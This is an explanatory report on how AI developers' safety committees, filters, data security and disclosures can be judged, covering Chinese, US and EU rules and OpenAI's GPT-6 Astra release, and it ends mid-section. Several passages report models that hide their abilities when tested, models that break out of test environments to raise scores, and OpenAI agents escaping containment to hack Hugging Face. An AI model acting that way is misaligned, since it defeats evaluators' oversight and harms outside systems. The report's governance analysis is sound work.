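# Safety management inside large-model developers: committees, content filters and data security, and how to judge whether they work

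## What full-lifecycle safety management covers and what counts as evidence of it

Full-lifecycle safety management means controlling an AI model's risks at every stage, from the collection of its training data to its withdrawal from use. The companies that practise it are large-model developers, which train general-purpose AI models themselves rather than only building products on them. Chinese, American and European developers have all promised some version of it. Outsiders such as regulators and customers must judge whether a developer keeps that promise mostly from the company's own descriptions.

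Those descriptions concern controls, which are rules, bodies or technical systems meant to reduce a risk. Most of the controls that developers advertise fall into four families. Committees review risks and either advise on releases or decide them. Safety work before release covers choosing the training data, training the model and testing it. Content filters sit outside the model, check users' inputs and the model's outputs, and can block, change or escalate them. Data security protects user data, training data and the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training that make up the model.

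### The stages of a model's life

A developer starts by gathering text, images and code, much of it from the public internet. This data contains private information, falsehoods and abuse, and possibly material that an attacker planted to make the finished model misbehave (data poisoning). Developers therefore screen sources, clean the data and supervise the people who label it. During training, the model can still pick up dangerous knowledge or bad habits from the data that remains. Developers address this with alignment training, in which they show the model examples of good answers, show it pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same question, or score several of its answers and reinforce the best.

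After training, developers test the model by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make it fail. Red-teaming can miss weaknesses that training left behind, either because the questions are too narrow or because some models behave better when they detect a test. At release, the risk is that people at the company decide to ship the model despite poor results. The control is a release gate, where a named decision-maker checks that the model meets stated criteria before it goes into wider use.

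Once the model is public, users coax it into forbidden answers, attackers hide instructions in documents that it will read, and private data can leak. Filters, access limits and monitoring belong to this stage. An update can invalidate earlier test results, since a retrained model is in effect a new one, and the developer then needs to test again. At retirement, old versions remain in customers' products and old conversations remain on servers, so the developer needs a shut-off date and a deletion rule. A shut-off date achieves little for an open-weight model, because anyone can download and run the weights and nobody can recall the copies.

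Controls added late in a model's lifecycle cannot fully make up for missing early ones. Firms that build on someone else's model know little about its data or parameters, so they can only add guardrails or a knowledge base afterwards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, says in its 2026 research report on AI safety governance (*人工智能安全治理研究报告*) that such additions do not effectively prevent risks that arise inside the model.

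### Safety, security and *anquan*

Chinese developers use one word, *anquan* (安全), for all of this. English separates safety, roughly the avoidance of harm that a system causes, from security, roughly protection against attackers. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), which proposes a separate Chinese term for security, explains that Chinese engineers have long translated both as *anquan*, along with functional safety and cybersecurity. Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, renders the word as "safety/security" in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

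The word also covers political content. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated China's 2024 requirements for generative AI, which list more than 30 risks. Alongside risks familiar anywhere, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal information, the list covers how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. According to Alex Colville of the China Media Project, the successor standard, in force since November 2025, requires developers to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly. They must also guard against 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top of the list. A model must pass testing before it can launch legally in China.

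Colville also asked three Chinese models, in English, about Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models gave a stock reply about government policy, while Alibaba's named some programmes and also praised official ones. One question to three models proves little about how often such answers occur. But Colville reached DeepSeek's model through a third-party host, which suggests that its stock reply came from training and not from a filter on the company's own site.

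How much this matters is disputed. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, saw a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers on the need for safeguards. Colville replied that ten of the 17 Chinese companies that signed the industry's safety commitments had also contributed to the standard, so the standard shows what they mean by "safety". Both readings can be right, because a company can test for weapons knowledge and for political deviation with the same team and the same question bank, and report both as safety work. An outsider therefore needs to know how many test questions, staff and blocked answers concern each risk. Without these figures, a foreign customer may not realise that a well-run programme's main purpose is one the customer does not share.

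### Where the promise comes from

Companies were using the lifecycle idea before any of the joint commitments. In February 2024, Deng's *Exploration & Practice on Generative AI Governance* (2024) presented Alibaba's "life-cycle approach" in four steps: model training, service launch, content generation and content dissemination. Three months later, 16 companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to assess risks "across the AI lifecycle", including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds beyond which a risk is intolerable, explain how they chose them, and assign roles and resources to the work. They undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep a risk below its threshold. By the French AI summit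 of February 2025, each company was to publish a safety framework, which is a policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards and decisions.

That last promise had a deadline and required companies to publish a framework, so outsiders could see who broke it. The number of signatories later grew to twenty. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that eight of them had published no framework by November 2025. The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu (now Z.ai), MiniMax and 01.ai, were among the eight.

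In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Among them were Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. The six commitments are:

1. Appoint a leader responsible for safety, set up specialist teams, define risk baselines and manage risk "throughout the entire AI development and deployment life cycle".
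2. Red-team models before each release or update.
3. Detect data poisoning, encrypt operational data and restrict access to it.
4. Run penetration tests on infrastructure and prepare for incidents.
5. Disclose safety measures and each model's capabilities, limits and risks.
6. Research frontier risks, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots.

Singer found the Chinese text's wording so close to the Seoul text that he thought direct influence likely. He also found that the Chinese text has more detail on data and infrastructure, and a line on open-source releases that the Seoul text lacks, while the Seoul text focuses on red lines and what a company does when a model crosses one. The Chinese signatories promised "risk baselines" but did not commit to stopping if a model crossed them.

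In July 2025, CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that work on AI safety, extended the commitments in its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025). The framework added a seventh commitment, on international cooperation. The sixth now covers the misuse of AI in high-risk settings but no longer mentions uncontrollable elements. None of the three texts mentions retirement, so a company that kept every commitment would still leave part of the lifecycle uncovered.

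### The CAICT framework

CAICT, which led the drafting of the Chinese commitments, turned them into a list of tasks in its January 2026 report. It calls the scheme "two horizontals, three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are development, deployment and application.

| | Development | Deployment | Application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Set red lines and acceptable levels of risk; assess impact at project approval and risk after major changes | Test settings, attached data and guardrails before launch; scan for vulnerabilities; keep updating | Build risk tools into business processes; complete official assessment and filing; label AI output |
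| Technology | Screen and clean data; align the model; red-team it; test for false statements and deceptive behaviour | Secure the cloud, software frameworks and code; run guardrails | Control access, watermark output, verify identities, detect fakes, monitor for incidents |

The guardrails have three levels. Keyword lists catch plainly harmful requests, semantic models infer the intent behind disguised requests, and a third level limits what an AI agent may do, for example by pausing it before a sensitive action. CAICT's framework also includes written rules approved by management, a specialist governance body and regular internal audits, all of which apply across the whole lifecycle.

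CAICT identifies three obstacles. Safety is usually assigned to one business department, but managing it takes IT, research, legal and compliance staff from across the company. CAICT describes this as a small department struggling to move a large group. Traditional data-security rules often don't cover how training data is sourced and cleaned. Red-teaming methods and test standards differ so much that results from different institutions are hard to compare.

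The report gives little evidence about any one company, though. CAICT serves as the alliance's secretariat and thanks Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for their help. It mentions that Tencent and Alibaba have set up safety governance bodies but doesn't give their names, members or powers. Twenty-two companies had signed the 2024 commitments by then, and 18 had disclosed 43 practices under them. CAICT looks to future testing to ensure that such disclosures are true, which implies that their accuracy has not yet been established.

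### Four grades of evidence

A simple scale helps to sort what a developer offers as proof. Take a content filter as the example.

- **Grade 1, a developer's statement.** The company writes that it filters harmful content.
- **Grade 2, a checkable detail or record.** It publishes the categories it blocks, the date of the last change, or the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the filter wrongly blocks.
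- **Grade 3, operation checked by someone independent.** An outside tester sends prompts or inspects logs and confirms that the filter runs as described.
- **Grade 4, a measured effect on behaviour or harm.** A comparison with the filter on and off shows how many harmful answers it prevents.

Each grade applies to a single claim, so one company may have grade 3 evidence for its data security and grade 1 evidence for its committee. An average of the two would be meaningless. A grade 4 result should also include the name of whoever took the measurement, since it may have been the developer itself.

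The scale comes from financial auditing, where people have long judged controls they do not run. *AS 2201*, the PCAOB standard that US auditors use to examine a listed company's controls over financial reporting, separates design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. Design effectiveness is whether a control would do its job if competent people with the necessary authority ran it as written, and operating effectiveness is whether they do run it that way. For example, a safety committee whose stated purpose is to stop unsafe releases may fail on design because it can only advise, even if it meets every week, while a committee with a full veto fails on operation if it has never met.

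The standard also ranks tests by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From least to most, the tests are asking staff, watching the work, inspecting documents, and repeating the control oneself. Asking staff is never enough on its own. A company's web page is weaker evidence than an interview because readers can't ask follow-up questions.

Other rules in the standard are also useful here. Concluding that a control is failing takes less evidence than concluding that it works, so one well-documented breakdown can outweigh many pages of policy. Yet a control can be effective despite some deviations, and a single jailbreak does not show that a filter is worthless. An auditor whose access the company restricts must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. Outsiders who have seen only grade 1 material about a control are in much the same position, and should rate it "unknown" rather than "absent".

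### Why structures can leave the work unchanged

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) offers a sociological explanation for programmes that exist mainly on paper. It argues that organisations adopt offices, programmes and procedures because law, professions and public opinion treat these as marks of a responsible organisation. Adopting them brings legitimacy, and with it money and some protection from blame, whether or not they achieve anything. One of the paper's examples is the no-smoking sign, which a company needs to avoid charges of negligence even if nobody enforces it.

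General rules often fit daily work badly, and following them takes time. Organisations then resolve the conflict by decoupling, which means they keep the formal structure visible but don't follow it in daily work. Goals become vague, data on results disappear and inspections become a formality. Outsiders such as boards, accreditors and government agencies go along with this because they often find it easier to accept a credential than to check the work behind it. Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling most where output is hard to appraise. Model safety is hard to appraise because success consists largely of harms that did not happen.

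Direct evidence from AI developers is scarce. *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that regulatory pressure multiplies visible AI governance bodies without a matching gain in operational control, but this has yet to be tested. There is firmer evidence that companies can benefit from symbolic disclosure. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) cites a large-sample study by Liu and Li in which such disclosure about AI made bank loans easier to get. Those disclosures concerned AI capability, so it is still unclear whether lenders or customers reward empty safety claims in the same way.

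Decoupling need not involve deceit. Meyer and Rowan called the good faith that ceremony produces "in no way fraudulent", because people who publicly commit to a structure also work behind the scenes to make things run. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking it or muddling through?*, studied 17 multinationals through 359 interviews and found that firms under identical pressures separated policy from practice for different reasons, some intentionally and some because local units improvised without coordination. Better coordination may close the second kind of gap, and CAICT's small department in a large group looks like an example of that kind.

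Outside rules can also give substance to a safety programme that is partly for show. Singer recounts that working groups of the China AI Industry Alliance drew up recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and that these later became a foundation for binding Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Such rules can build on what a company already has in place if it has appointed a responsible leader and written its procedures. The date of an assessment therefore matters, as does the direction of change since the last one.

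A developer can follow its safety policy faithfully and still get no closer to the policy's goal. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends, and distinguish it from the gap between policy and practice. They consider the means-ends gap more common, and warn that it leads to increasingly complex structures, constant reform and a drain on core goals. For example, a developer could put all 2,000 questions to its model every month and still miss the most important failure. Grade 3 evidence can rule out a gap between policy and practice, but only grade 4 evidence bears on whether the practice achieves its goal.

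### An example: Alibaba's governance page

Alibaba publishes its lifecycle claim in Alibaba's *Model Governance*, a web page about its Qwen models.

| What Alibaba writes | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Governance runs "throughout the entire model lifecycle" and is "built in by design" | 1 | No date, record or decider to check. The list of stages ends at "real-world application", short of retirement |
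| Six principles, from people-centricity to open co-governance | 1 | These are aims, too broad for anyone to show a breach |
| Phases from algorithm design to content generation, then use guidance | 1 | The division shows how Alibaba sorts the work, which is no record of the work |
| A list of prohibited uses, such as facial recognition without explicit consent | 2 | Specific enough to test the service against. It proves the rule, not the enforcement |
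| A qualified professional must review output in high-risk decisions | 2 | Again a clear rule, but the customer has to carry it out |
| Moderation systems "detect and block unsafe prompts and outputs" | 1 | No detection or false-positive rate. Outside testing could raise the grade |
| Enforcement by "automated checks, human review, and reports from users" | 1 | No count of reviewers, reports or decisions |
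| "Safeguards are regularly updated" | 1 | No dates and no list of changes |
| Penalties from warnings to loss of access | 1 | Alibaba writes that "the Qwen model may investigate", so no person or unit is answerable |

Alibaba Cloud gives more detail elsewhere, describing automated screening, human review and the filtering of personal information before training. This description is more specific, but it stays at grade 1 because it includes no figures or records. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of a Stanford index of how much developers disclose, gave Alibaba 0 for explaining how it acquires training data. The raters had Qwen3's technical report, which cites 36 trillion tokens (word fragments) and 119 languages, but those figures don't explain how Alibaba acquired the data. The score measures disclosure, so the company's actual controls may be better or worse than it suggests.

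The claim to cover "real-world application" is also limited because customers can run Qwen on their own machines, as Alibaba's *Qwen* page advertises. Alibaba can suspend accounts on its own service, but it can't do this to someone running a downloaded copy, and the download doesn't include its moderation system. A customer who plans to host the model should therefore disregard those two controls and ask what the training achieved.

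## Which documents developers publish or file, and what each can prove

Alibaba's governance page is the weakest kind of evidence among the documents a developer produces. The company wrote it, no outsider had to approve it, and Alibaba can change it at any time. Other documents are stronger evidence because an outsider checks them or because a false statement in them can cost the company money. The table lists the main types, roughly in order of how risky they are to falsify, starting with the least risky.

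| Document | Who writes it | Who checks it | If it is false | Highest usual grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page or pledge | Communications or policy staff | Nobody | Embarrassment; at most a consumer-protection case | 2 |
| Sustainability report | The company | Sometimes an assurance firm, for selected figures | Stock-exchange or securities action if the company is listed | 2, or 3 for assured figures |
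| Safety framework | The developer's safety and legal staff | Usually nobody before publication | In California, a civil penalty | 2 |
| System card | The teams that built and tested the model | Sometimes outside testers | In California, a civil penalty for some statements | 4, for tests of the model |
| Regulatory filing | The developer | A regulator, to varying depth | Fines, or suspension of the service | 3, though the public often sees only grade 2 |
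| Listing prospectus | The company, its banks and lawyers | Auditors, the exchange, a securities regulator | Lawsuits and possible prosecution | 2, or 3 for audited figures |

A system card can get a higher grade than a prospectus because the grade depends on what a document reports. The threat of a lawsuit makes statements in a prospectus more believable, but the prospectus may contain only a page or two about model safety.

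### Pledges and the Chinese disclosures of July 2025

A pledge is like a statement on a developer's web page, except that it is signed and sometimes sets a deadline, like the one for the Seoul frameworks. A consumer regulator could in principle treat a false safety claim as deceptive advertising, but only if the claim is specific enough to be false, and phrases like "built in by design" are too vague.

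In July 2025, DeepSeek and other large companies disclosed how they had carried out the Chinese commitments they signed in December 2024. CAICT promoted the results at that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai. By January 2026, CAICT had counted 43 practices, an average of fewer than two and a half per reporting company for six commitments, and four signatories had disclosed nothing.

The companies described their own work, so these disclosures are grade 2 at best until outsiders see the results of the testing CAICT has promised.

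Observers disagree about whether DeepSeek skipped a second round of commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* treats the CnAISDA framework of July 2025 as that second round and calls DeepSeek "conspicuously absent" from it. If so, China's best-known developer may have backed away from promises it had made seven months earlier. Critics of this reading say that DeepSeek had nothing to sign, because the July text was the industry alliance's plan for further work, and that DeepSeek had just reported on the first round.

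The text, which the Chinese security news site 安全内参 republished, mostly supports the critics. It is written on behalf of CnAISDA's members, and CAICT unveiled it together with Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and another research institute. No company signatures appear on it, so Alibaba is as absent as DeepSeek. AI Frontiers doesn't name any company that did join. Calling the text a work plan is an exaggeration, though, since it consists of seven promises. A dated list of company signatories would settle the matter, but without one, DeepSeek's absence isn't evidence of its intentions. Whether DeepSeek keeps its 2024 promises is a separate question.

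### Sustainability reports

Large listed developers, including Alibaba and Tencent, describe their AI governance in annual sustainability reports. Some of these reports come with an assurance firm's statement, which covers only the figures it lists, typically emissions, energy use and workforce numbers. Readers can mistake this statement for an audit of the whole report. Most such statements give only "limited assurance", meaning that the firm did a lighter review than an audit and found no sign of material error. If the statement lists no AI figures, the AI chapter is no stronger as evidence than a page on the company's website.

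Their main advantage is that they come out every year, so a reader can compare two editions to see whether a safety committee has changed its name, lost its chair or disappeared.

### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework can prove that a company had a certain rule on a certain date, but not that anyone followed it. *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight developers, lists dated frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Most were already in their second or a later version.

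Revisions can be easy to miss. Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework on April 17, 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the changes, this was the company's only framework update without a press release. The update merged two risk areas, tightened a security standard and added a section on governance, which the analysis describes as thin. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), the company's announcement of the previous version, still has September 22, 2025 at the top and a short note about the April update further down, so someone who copied only the first date would attribute outdated rules to the company.

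System cards can offer stronger evidence because they include test results. A card that includes a measurement of how much a safeguard reduces harmful answers is grade 4 evidence for that safeguard, and is more convincing if a named outside organisation ran the test. But the developer usually chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and the card describes the model only as it was on the day of release. It also contains little information about the company. For example, a good score on a test of weapons knowledge doesn't show whether anyone had the power to stop the launch after a bad one.

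Until recently both kinds of document were voluntary almost everywhere. That has changed for the largest developers in California and the EU.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which also have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. According to National Law Review, they must also review the framework at least once a year and update it within 30 days of a material change.

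Every covered developer must also publish a report when it releases a new model. The report includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions on them, and a way for users to contact the developer, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. Many companies can meet these requirements in their system cards.

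The penalty clause changes what a published framework is worth. It appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and it allows up to $1 million per violation when a large developer:

- fails to publish or submit a required document,
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement,
- fails to report an incident, or
- "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework".

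The last item turns a company's own promise into a legal duty. It also gives the company a reason to promise little, since a vague framework is hard to breach. California still has to decide how detailed frameworks should be, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out the law.

The law has other limits. Only the state's Attorney General can bring a case, so a customer who relied on a false framework can't sue under the law. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million during drafting. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue per violation. Legislators also exempted false statements that a company made in good faith if they were reasonable at the time.

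Some of the most useful documents are not public. California's *SB 53* requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law exempts both kinds of report from the state's public records law, so an outsider can ask a company whether it filed a report but can't get the report from the state.

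The threshold for reporting under SB 53 is also high, because legislators limited several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of their containment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state found the incident below the threshold. The absence of a report under SB 53 therefore doesn't prove that a developer has had no serious breach. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's broader earlier bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

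No penalty case under California's law appears to have become public by early December 2026. According to the law firm ZwillGen, annual state reports with anonymised, aggregated incident data begin on January 1, 2027. These will be more useful for judging the industry than for judging one company. New York and Illinois have since passed laws on transparency, frameworks and incident reports, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

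### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers companies one way to show that they comply. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) stresses that the Code is voluntary. A company that declines to sign it, as Meta did in 2025, is still bound by the Act and has to demonstrate compliance some other way.

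Three measures in the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), deal with how a company organises itself.

**Measure 8.1** requires the company to define and document responsibilities for systemic risk at every level. The Code separates four roles. The board or one of its committees provides oversight. The managers whose work creates the risk, such as a head of research, own it. Someone outside research and product development, such as a chief risk officer, handles support and monitoring. Internal audit or an equivalent provides assurance by checking the others and reporting to the board.

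**Measure 8.2** requires developers to give the people with those jobs enough staff, money, information and computing power. A team can't test a large model properly without enough computing power.

**Measure 8.3 (risk culture)** requires leaders to promote a healthy attitude to risk. The Code lists signs of this: staff can challenge decisions, those who assess risk have some independence, people actually use internal reporting channels, and the company doesn't retaliate against those who raise concerns.

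A company can quickly meet the first measure on paper by assigning titles. Latham & Watkins warns that the Code's compliance and audit structures may conflict with the way companies already divide responsibility. Meyer and Rowan would expect this kind of mismatch to produce decoupling, in which the formal structure is kept separate from the actual work. An outsider learns more by asking for the risk officer's budget and share of computing power than for an organisation chart.

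Signatories also owe the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisor for these models, several documents:

- **The framework.** The AI Office gets the full text within five business days after the company confirms it, and the same applies to updates.
- **A Model Report for each model.** This is due by the time the model goes on the EU market, although a company acting in good faith may send an interim version and take up to 15 more business days. It must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would fail.
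- **Serious incident reports.** The first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. A serious cybersecurity breach has a five-day deadline whether or not anyone gets hurt, so the Code can reach events that SB 53 leaves out.

A Model Report would be an excellent source for assessing a company, particularly the part on how the reasoning could fail. Few outsiders will see a complete one, because the Code only requires companies to publish summaries, and only as far as these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. A customer can still ask for the full report under a confidentiality agreement, and even a refusal would be informative.

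The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incorrect or misleading information. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, which could produce grade 3 evidence if it published the findings.

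### China's security assessment and filing

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 15, 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and a filing before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general-purpose chatbots. The company submits its assessment to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), along with items such as its labelling rules for training data, its blocked keywords and its test questions. The provincial office reviews the material and passes it to the national CAC, which makes the final decision. The assessment follows the national standard for generative AI and its bank of test questions.

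Successful services appear on public lists with the name of the model and the company. Services must also display the model's filing number, so anyone can check in a few minutes whether a company's claim to have filed is true. That check supports only a narrow grade 3 claim, that a regulator reviewed this service and let it launch. The assessment report stays private, so outsiders can't see which tests the model did poorly on, how many attempts it needed, or how much of the review concerned political content. The filing covers a service offered to the public in China, not models that a company uses only internally or copies that a foreign customer downloads.

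Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service, and separate laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information provide for fines. In July 2025, for example, Guangdong's internet regulator took down an AI app that broke the rules, according to the law firm Merits & Tree. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* notes that China also revised its Cybersecurity Law in 2025 to include a clause on AI.

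The filing is weaker evidence for some controls than for others. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at a technical centre of the CAC, said in September 2026 that China's compliance testing still lacked regular specialist tests for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of guardrails. These remarks, reported by the state-media outlet 央广网 in *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), come from inside the regulator's own organisation and are a good reason not to treat a filing number as proof that a company's filters work.

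### What TC260's Framework 3.0 adds

Wang was speaking about the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published on September 14, 2026. TC260 asks developers to build safety into every step from design and development to launch, operation and retirement. The industry commitments left out retirement. TC260 also asks companies to have internal rules and emergency procedures that let them detect, trace and deal with problems. It grades risks by where people use a system, how capable it is and how widely it has spread, and expects stronger measures for higher grades.

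The framework is unusually explicit about what outsiders can't check. It describes the safety mechanisms of closed models as opaque and hard to audit, and warns that users can remove those mechanisms from open-weight models. It also describes models that detected they were being tested and hid their abilities, and others that broke out of a test environment into real systems to raise their scores. If a model can hide its abilities from evaluators, a passing test result in a system card or filing is weaker evidence than it looks.

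Framework 3.0 is guidance rather than mandatory law, the legal scholar Wen Yuheng said in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), a state-television interview. Wen said regulators can still use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, and that following it may win users' trust. 央广网 reports that one of the framework's supporters described a system of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A company that cites the framework should therefore be able to name the kind of check it went through. If it can't, its claim of compliance is grade 1.

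### Listing prospectuses

When a company sells shares to the public, it must describe its business in a prospectus. Its banks and lawyers investigate the company, auditors check the accounts, and the exchange and securities regulator ask questions before approving the listing. In Hong Kong, directors can owe investors compensation and face prosecution for an untrue statement in the prospectus, and leaving out something important can count as an untrue statement.

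This liability gives companies a reason to admit weaknesses. A company has no reason to mention on its web page that a filter fails, but in the risk factors section of a prospectus it protects itself by warning investors early. Many of these warnings are boilerplate that would fit any AI company. The useful ones give a date, an amount or a named regulator. Prospectuses can also reveal spending, staff numbers and pending legal cases that appear nowhere else. But they describe the company at one moment, so readers need later annual reports for current information. Two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, have published prospectuses that can be read this way.

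### How to work through a company's documents

1. **List each claim separately.** "We have a safety committee that reviews every release" contains at least two claims, that the committee exists and that it reviews every release. A document may support the first and have nothing on the second.

2. **Find the strongest document for each claim.** Start at the bottom of the table above and work up. Check who supplied the information as well as who published it. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Anthropic's framework as substantially implemented "as according to the company survey response". The publisher is independent, but the claim is still grade 1.

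3. **Date the document.** Record the version number and the date of the last update, and note which model it covers. A system card for last year's model is no evidence about this year's.

4. **Compare versions.** Save a copy, because companies replace pages without notice. Look for deleted commitments, and for verbs that have softened from "will" to "may". To see what a framework ought to contain, set it beside the model framework from the evaluation nonprofit METR (2025), which marks the parts that come from the EU Code and those that come from SB 53.

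5. **Record silence as "unknown", not "absent".** In another of its comparisons, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the institute wrote "No information found" beside OpenAI's framework for reporting serious incidents. That wording leaves open whether OpenAI had one and kept it private. Where the law requires publication, the missing document is a finding in its own right. A large developer with no published framework is breaking California law, even though it may have good safety controls that nobody outside can see.

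## Safety committees and who can stop a release

Developers often mention a safety committee in their safety frameworks and system cards, and they cite these committees as proof that they take risk seriously. Some committees can stop a release, while others can only advise the people who decide on it. A committee's name is a poor guide to its authority, because companies use "council", "group" and "board" for both kinds.

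### The bodies a developer can set up

A working-level safety team designs and runs the tests and builds the safeguards, so its members know the most about the model's failings, but they usually have little say over the launch date. They send their findings to a cross-functional review group, in which senior staff from areas such as research, security and law discuss the evidence and recommend what to do. An accountable executive then makes the decision.

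A board committee can question or reverse the executive's release decision, though its members are usually part-time and depend on managers for information. Internal audit reports to the board on whether everyone else followed the rules, and takes no part in the decision.

Auditors sort these bodies using the three-lines model from their professional association, the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who build and run the product and are responsible for its risks. The second line is the specialists who set rules, question the builders and monitor their work. The third line is internal audit, and the board oversees all three. The model separates these roles to stop people from assessing their own work, and the EU Code separates responsibilities for the same reason.

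AI developers may find it hard to separate the first line from the second, because the researchers who train a model to refuse dangerous requests may be the only people in the company who can measure how well it refuses. If one team does both jobs, the company has no real second line, even if its organisation chart lists one.

### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 illustrates how the company's review group, executive decision and board committee fit together. The rules come from its April 2025 policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*. A model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability must have sufficient safeguards before release. One that reaches the "Critical" level must also have them during development.

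Staff first test the model and report what it can do. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. On September 1, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating, the first for any OpenAI model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in one lab test, Astra took 29 hours to find unknown flaws in a widely used browser and break into a build that lacked some protections. It broke into the official release 12 hours later. Irregular, an outside security lab, reported more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges in one test suite, compared with 34 for an earlier model, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI still chose the Critical rating, which brought stricter duties. This suggests that staff could report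 an unwelcome finding and have it accepted.

Staff then describe the protections in an internal Safeguards Report. The system card contains a public summary, which leaves out details that would help attackers.

The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a cross-functional group of OpenAI leaders who recommend what safeguards a model needs. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. For Astra, OpenAI writes that the report informed the group's recommendation and leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient for launch. This wording doesn't separate the recommendation from the decision, so a reader can't tell whether anyone objected. It is grade 2 evidence that the review took place, but very weak evidence that the group could have changed the outcome.

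The board's Safety and Security Committee can reverse a release decision or order a different course. The card describes the Astra decision only as far as leadership, so the committee's part in that launch is unknown.

OpenAI had been preparing for the Critical rating since early August. It confirmed the rating on September 1 and published the card two days later.

A more serious problem is that the group had no written standard for what was "sufficient," so its members had to agree on a meaning themselves. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, points out that the Preparedness Framework didn't specify safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked Astra's possible rating to an urgent need for stronger monitoring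 and containment. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI also promised that month to update the framework, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical.

OpenAI also required Astra to pass alignment tests before internal use, and then limited access for a period before its own staff could use the model widely. OpenAI paused work that didn't meet the new safeguards.

Later documents extend this approach. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, a model now undergoes one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. The earlier checks are useful because a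 model can cause harm before launch, but an outsider still needs to know who can fail a model at each one.

### Which OpenAI rules carry a penalty

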